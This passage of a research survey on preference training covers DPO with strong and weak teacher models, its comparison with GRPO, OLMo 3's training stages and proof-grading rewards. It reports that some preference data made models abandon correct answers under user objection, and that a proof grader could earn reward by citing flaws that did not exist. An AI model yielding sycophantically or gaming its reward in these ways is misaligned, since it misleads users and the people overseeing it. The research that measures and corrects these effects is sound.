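The OLMo-2 models help to separate the effect of agreement from that of size, because the smaller one gives way more often. Preferring the smaller model raised how often the student gives way, while preferring the larger one left it almost unchanged. But the log-ratio does not fully explain the results, since Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring it doubled the student's rate.

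SFT on OLMo 3's chosen answers raised the rate only to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. SFT doesn't train on the rejected answers, so its loss doesn't include the difference between the teachers. Six other preference methods, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, gave rates of 32% to 45%, which suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the exact loss formula.

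The size of the effect depends heavily on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, the student changed its answer about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The test also used only questions the models had answered correctly, so it can't show whether the trained model had become more deferential or more likely to reconsider any answer, including a wrong one.

### Why removing bad examples largely failed

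A developer who finds an unwanted habit in a model would normally look for the training examples that caused it. Blank and colleagues tried to find them by comparing the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then looking for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the same way. Removing as many as 60,000 of the pairs this method ranked highest had little effect on the habit. In earlier work by other researchers, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

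The delta-learning pairs were also scored by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure changed the probabilities of the two answers. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs yielded to social pressure at most 3 percentage points more often than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from the training set didn't reduce how often students yielded.

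Both failures make sense if each pair carries a very small part of the signal. With random samples of the delta-learning data, the student's rate was 14% after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. A sample of 75,000 was enough to reach about the same rate as the full 260,000, whichever pairs it included. Removing a few tens of thousands of pairs still leaves plenty from the same two teachers.

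Changing the teachers worked better than filtering. For example, Tülu 3's original preference training lowered the rate from 11% to 7%, but the rate rose to 27% when Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts therefore did not cause the increase. The rate probably didn't rise with the original data because GPT-4o had selected answers from many models, including Tülu 3 itself, and no single model with a strong tendency to give way had written all the chosen answers. Blank and colleagues couldn't confirm this by calculating the log-ratio, because the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each answer.

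## When do preferences add to training on checkable answers?

A developer who can check every answer with a program may not need preferences at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers used verifiable rewards instead of RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous check. They therefore did not need a reward model, whose errors could have dominated the training. Preference training is easier to justify when a model must also do work that a program can't check, or when it prepares the model to learn more from checked answers.

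### Separating the signal from the algorithm

A study that compares DPO on preferences with GRPO on checked answers changes both the signal and the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this by testing both algorithms with both signals, always starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with an answer key. For general instructions, taken from real ChatGPT conversations, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. GRPO used these scores directly, while DPO used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

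The mathematics and instruction-following results in the table come from separate models. Math500, a set of 500 problems, was scored against an answer key. GPT-4o judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
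| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

For general instructions, as in mathematics, fresh answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing the answer-writing model every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as refreshing it after every update, and it lets a developer generate the answers for all 100 updates in parallel. The same interval made training on general instructions unstable.

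The win rates depend heavily on the judge. An older version of GPT-4 gave the online DPO model 83.1% on AlpacaEval, 20 points more than GPT-4o did. Athene-RM-8B also favoured long answers, and the models' answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing the version of each model with the highest length-adjusted reward.

They also tried to combine the strengths of the two algorithms on mathematics tasks. Training DPO on every pairing of a right and a wrong answer, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss. The likelihood term that had helped Pang and colleagues so much gave no benefit either, because the probability of the chosen answers did not fall much in these runs and the term had little to correct.

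### What each reward does to the other's tasks

Lanchantin and colleagues then used online DPO to train models on one kind of reward, on both together, or on one after the other:

| Reward | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Checked mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Reward model only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
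| Reward model, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then reward model | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone slightly improved instruction following, but training on the reward model alone reduced the model's correct answers on Math500 by about a quarter. When the model trained on mathematics first and then on the reward model, it lost all of its gains in mathematics. Mixing the two rewards from the start kept nearly all of those gains.

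Every combination of checked answers and the reward model beat the reward model alone on both instruction tests. Checked answers may therefore also make a model better at open-ended work, but extra data may explain some of the difference. The run with the reward model alone used only 1,000 prompts, while the run that used it after mathematics had 100,000. Extra instruction prompts can't explain, however, why a mathematics stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the instruction tests include some mathematics and programming questions, on which a purely preference-based reward is a poor guide.

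### Preferences before reinforcement learning

OLMo 3 Think, a family of open reasoning models, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its developers had used the same order for the previous generation, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. Most developers of open reasoning models had left out the preference stage because they associated it with matching human tastes, but *Olmo 3* treats it as a way to improve reasoning.

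The preference data covered 200,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, conversation and other areas. Following the delta learning hypothesis, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, both with reasoning traces. For OLMo 2, the developers had used a judge to rank answers from many models, but too few models with open reasoning traces existed to repeat this. They filtered the chosen answers but left errors in the rejected ones, because those errors could make the contrast more useful.

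Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9. *Olmo 3* suggests that SFT failed because the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already trained on. This is a conjecture, and the chosen answers were not poor, since they came from Qwen3-32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same tests.

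The next experiment ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model, either directly after SFT or after DPO:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

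In *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.4 points after DPO and by 1.8 points directly after SFT. The model with all three stages finished higher because DPO had given it a better start. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.8 may be noise.

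The gains from DPO and reinforcement learning partly overlapped. On AIME 2025, either stage alone raised the score by about 5 points, and the two together raised it by less than 7. DPO improved coding more, but reinforcement learning afterwards reversed some of that gain. Only reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions, such as a word limit.

One reason to run DPO before GRPO is that DPO increased the share of AIME problems the model could solve at least once in up to 32 attempts. GRPO can learn from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts will contain a success only about 8% of the time. If DPO raises that chance to 5%, about a third of the groups will.

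The results on PopQA, a test of factual recall, are more surprising. DPO raised the score of all four final OLMo 3 models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

These changes are much larger than the usual variation between runs on PopQA, which is under 0.2 points. The reinforcement learning stage mostly rewarded mathematics, code, precise instructions and general conversation, so it did little to reinforce recall of obscure facts. However, PopQA counts only correct answers. DPO may have made the models guess more often, in which case they would also have stated more falsehoods. Blank and colleagues found that similar pairs made OLMo-3-7B abandon correct answers more often when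 a user objected.

The reinforcement learning stage also used a model's judgement. Qwen3-32B scored each conversational answer from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Adding the judged conversations and other tasks let them raise IFEval scores without lowering AlpacaEval scores. Lanchantin and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from mixing rewards.

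### Answers that exist but are hard to match

Some answers, such as complicated mathematical expressions, fall between a number and an essay because they can be marked right or wrong but written in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests two kinds of checker for reinforcement learning, a program that applies fixed rules and a language model that compares the answer with a reference answer. The choice of checker made little difference for numbers and simple expressions, but a great deal for complex ones. GPT-OSS-120B reached 95% agreement on a test set for such checkers. A language model can therefore extend training on checked answers to complex expressions without preferences, as long as a reference answer exists.

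### Training on graded proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so the argument itself must be judged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs, then used its grades to reward a model that writes them. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those that were sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those that were fatally flawed. The grader was trained with GRPO and received a higher reward the closer its grades were to the mathematicians'.

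The grader could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low grade while citing a flaw that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms as well, and trained a second model to assess whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, but those ratings came from the same model used in the reward.

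The proof writer also had to review its own work. Leaving out a check on formatting, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,q$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $q$ is the quality of its self-review. If $q$ is 1, a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 when the writer admits the failure and nothing when it claims success. A perfect proof that it recognises as perfect earns 1.

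As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training labels. Shao and colleagues generated many reviews of each new proof and had the second model check every reported flaw. A proof received a low grade if enough reviews found flaws that the second model confirmed, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its grades agreed well with the experts' in spot checks.

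Experts then graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results depended on how the model was run as well as how it was trained. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, reviewed each 64 times, and revised the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds.

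In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on a model with only 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate results, deductions for particular gaps, and a list of common claims that deserve no credit. During GRPO training, GPT-OSS-20B used the scheme to score each proof from 0 to 7. Before GRPO, the model was trained with SFT on 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, some of them incorrect.

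| Training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| SFT on proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO on graded proofs | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, while IMO-AnswerBench has final answers to check. Imitation accounted for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench, but GRPO added almost 12 points on ProofBench. The 10-point rise on IMO-AnswerBench is the most interesting result on how reasoning relates to accuracy, because the model had trained on graded proofs, not questions with only a final answer. Qu and colleagues did not report the same training with a reward for final answers, so it is uncertain whether grading the argument was what helped.

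An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed on most problems with Gemini 3 Pro, whose grades were sometimes slightly generous. They differed widely in one case, where the evaluator rejected a long calculation because it contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. The untrained model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the evaluator attributed to heavy training on final answers.

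Both projects used graded proofs with GRPO instead of preference pairs, so training never had to favour one of two worthless proofs.

### Checking the grader

Reliable labels take a lot of work to produce, which limits how good a proof grader can become. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a large collection of labels that people audited, which takes less work than having people write them all. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which software can check every deduction of a formal proof. A written proof counts as correct if its Lean version passes the check and a language model confirms that the two versions match. They have to match because Lean checks only the formal version, which could be correct even if the written proof is faulty. These labels are more reliable than a model's opinion, but they still depend on a model to compare the two versions.

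Lean can't check most explanations or long factual answers, so developers can use rubrics instead. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates a fair amount of error in the rewards, but warns that results from rubrics depend strongly on the grader. In Chen and colleagues' three-part reward for long factual answers, the preference judgement did the most to keep the answers useful.

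### What developers recommend

OpenAI advises customers to choose a fine-tuning method by the kind of task. Its *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and advises against it for completely new tasks or where people have no clear preference. Its worked example is training a customer service assistant to prefer cheerful replies to blunt ones. For complex tasks in specialised fields, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's sampled answers. This method needs a model that already has some skill at the task. OpenAI's *Model optimization* adds that experts should agree on what a good answer is, and lists medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law as suitable uses.

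This division gives DPO a narrower role than the OLMo 3 results suggest, since DPO improved mathematics and code there. But OLMo 3's developers had 200,000 preference pairs built to differ in reasoning ability, while OpenAI was advising customers who might have a few thousand pairs.

The grader in reinforcement fine-tuning can combine an exact check with a model's judgment. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* shows how to train a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an exact check of the verdict, which must be "yes", "no" or "needs review". The other half comes from GPT-4o, which compares the model's explanation with the policy and a reference explanation. A correct verdict with an invented explanation earns 0.5, and so does a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation. The developer could change the weights if one of these mistakes were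 worse than the other.

Customers will soon lose access to both methods. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model. For the main GPT-4.1 models that support DPO, that happens eight days after the January cutoff. In an email quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI explained that newer models follow instructions better, so writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster. That is a reason for customers to stop fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models.

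Companies publish little about how they train their leading models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model's progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it says in the system card that it improved its grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. These descriptions don't show whether either company still uses preference pairs for reasoning or facts, or how much of the grading is done by people. Qu and colleagues likewise describe the training behind the leading proof-writing systems as largely undisclosed. For now, the most detailed evidence on how to combine preferences with checked answers comes from open models, which are weaker than the systems most people use.
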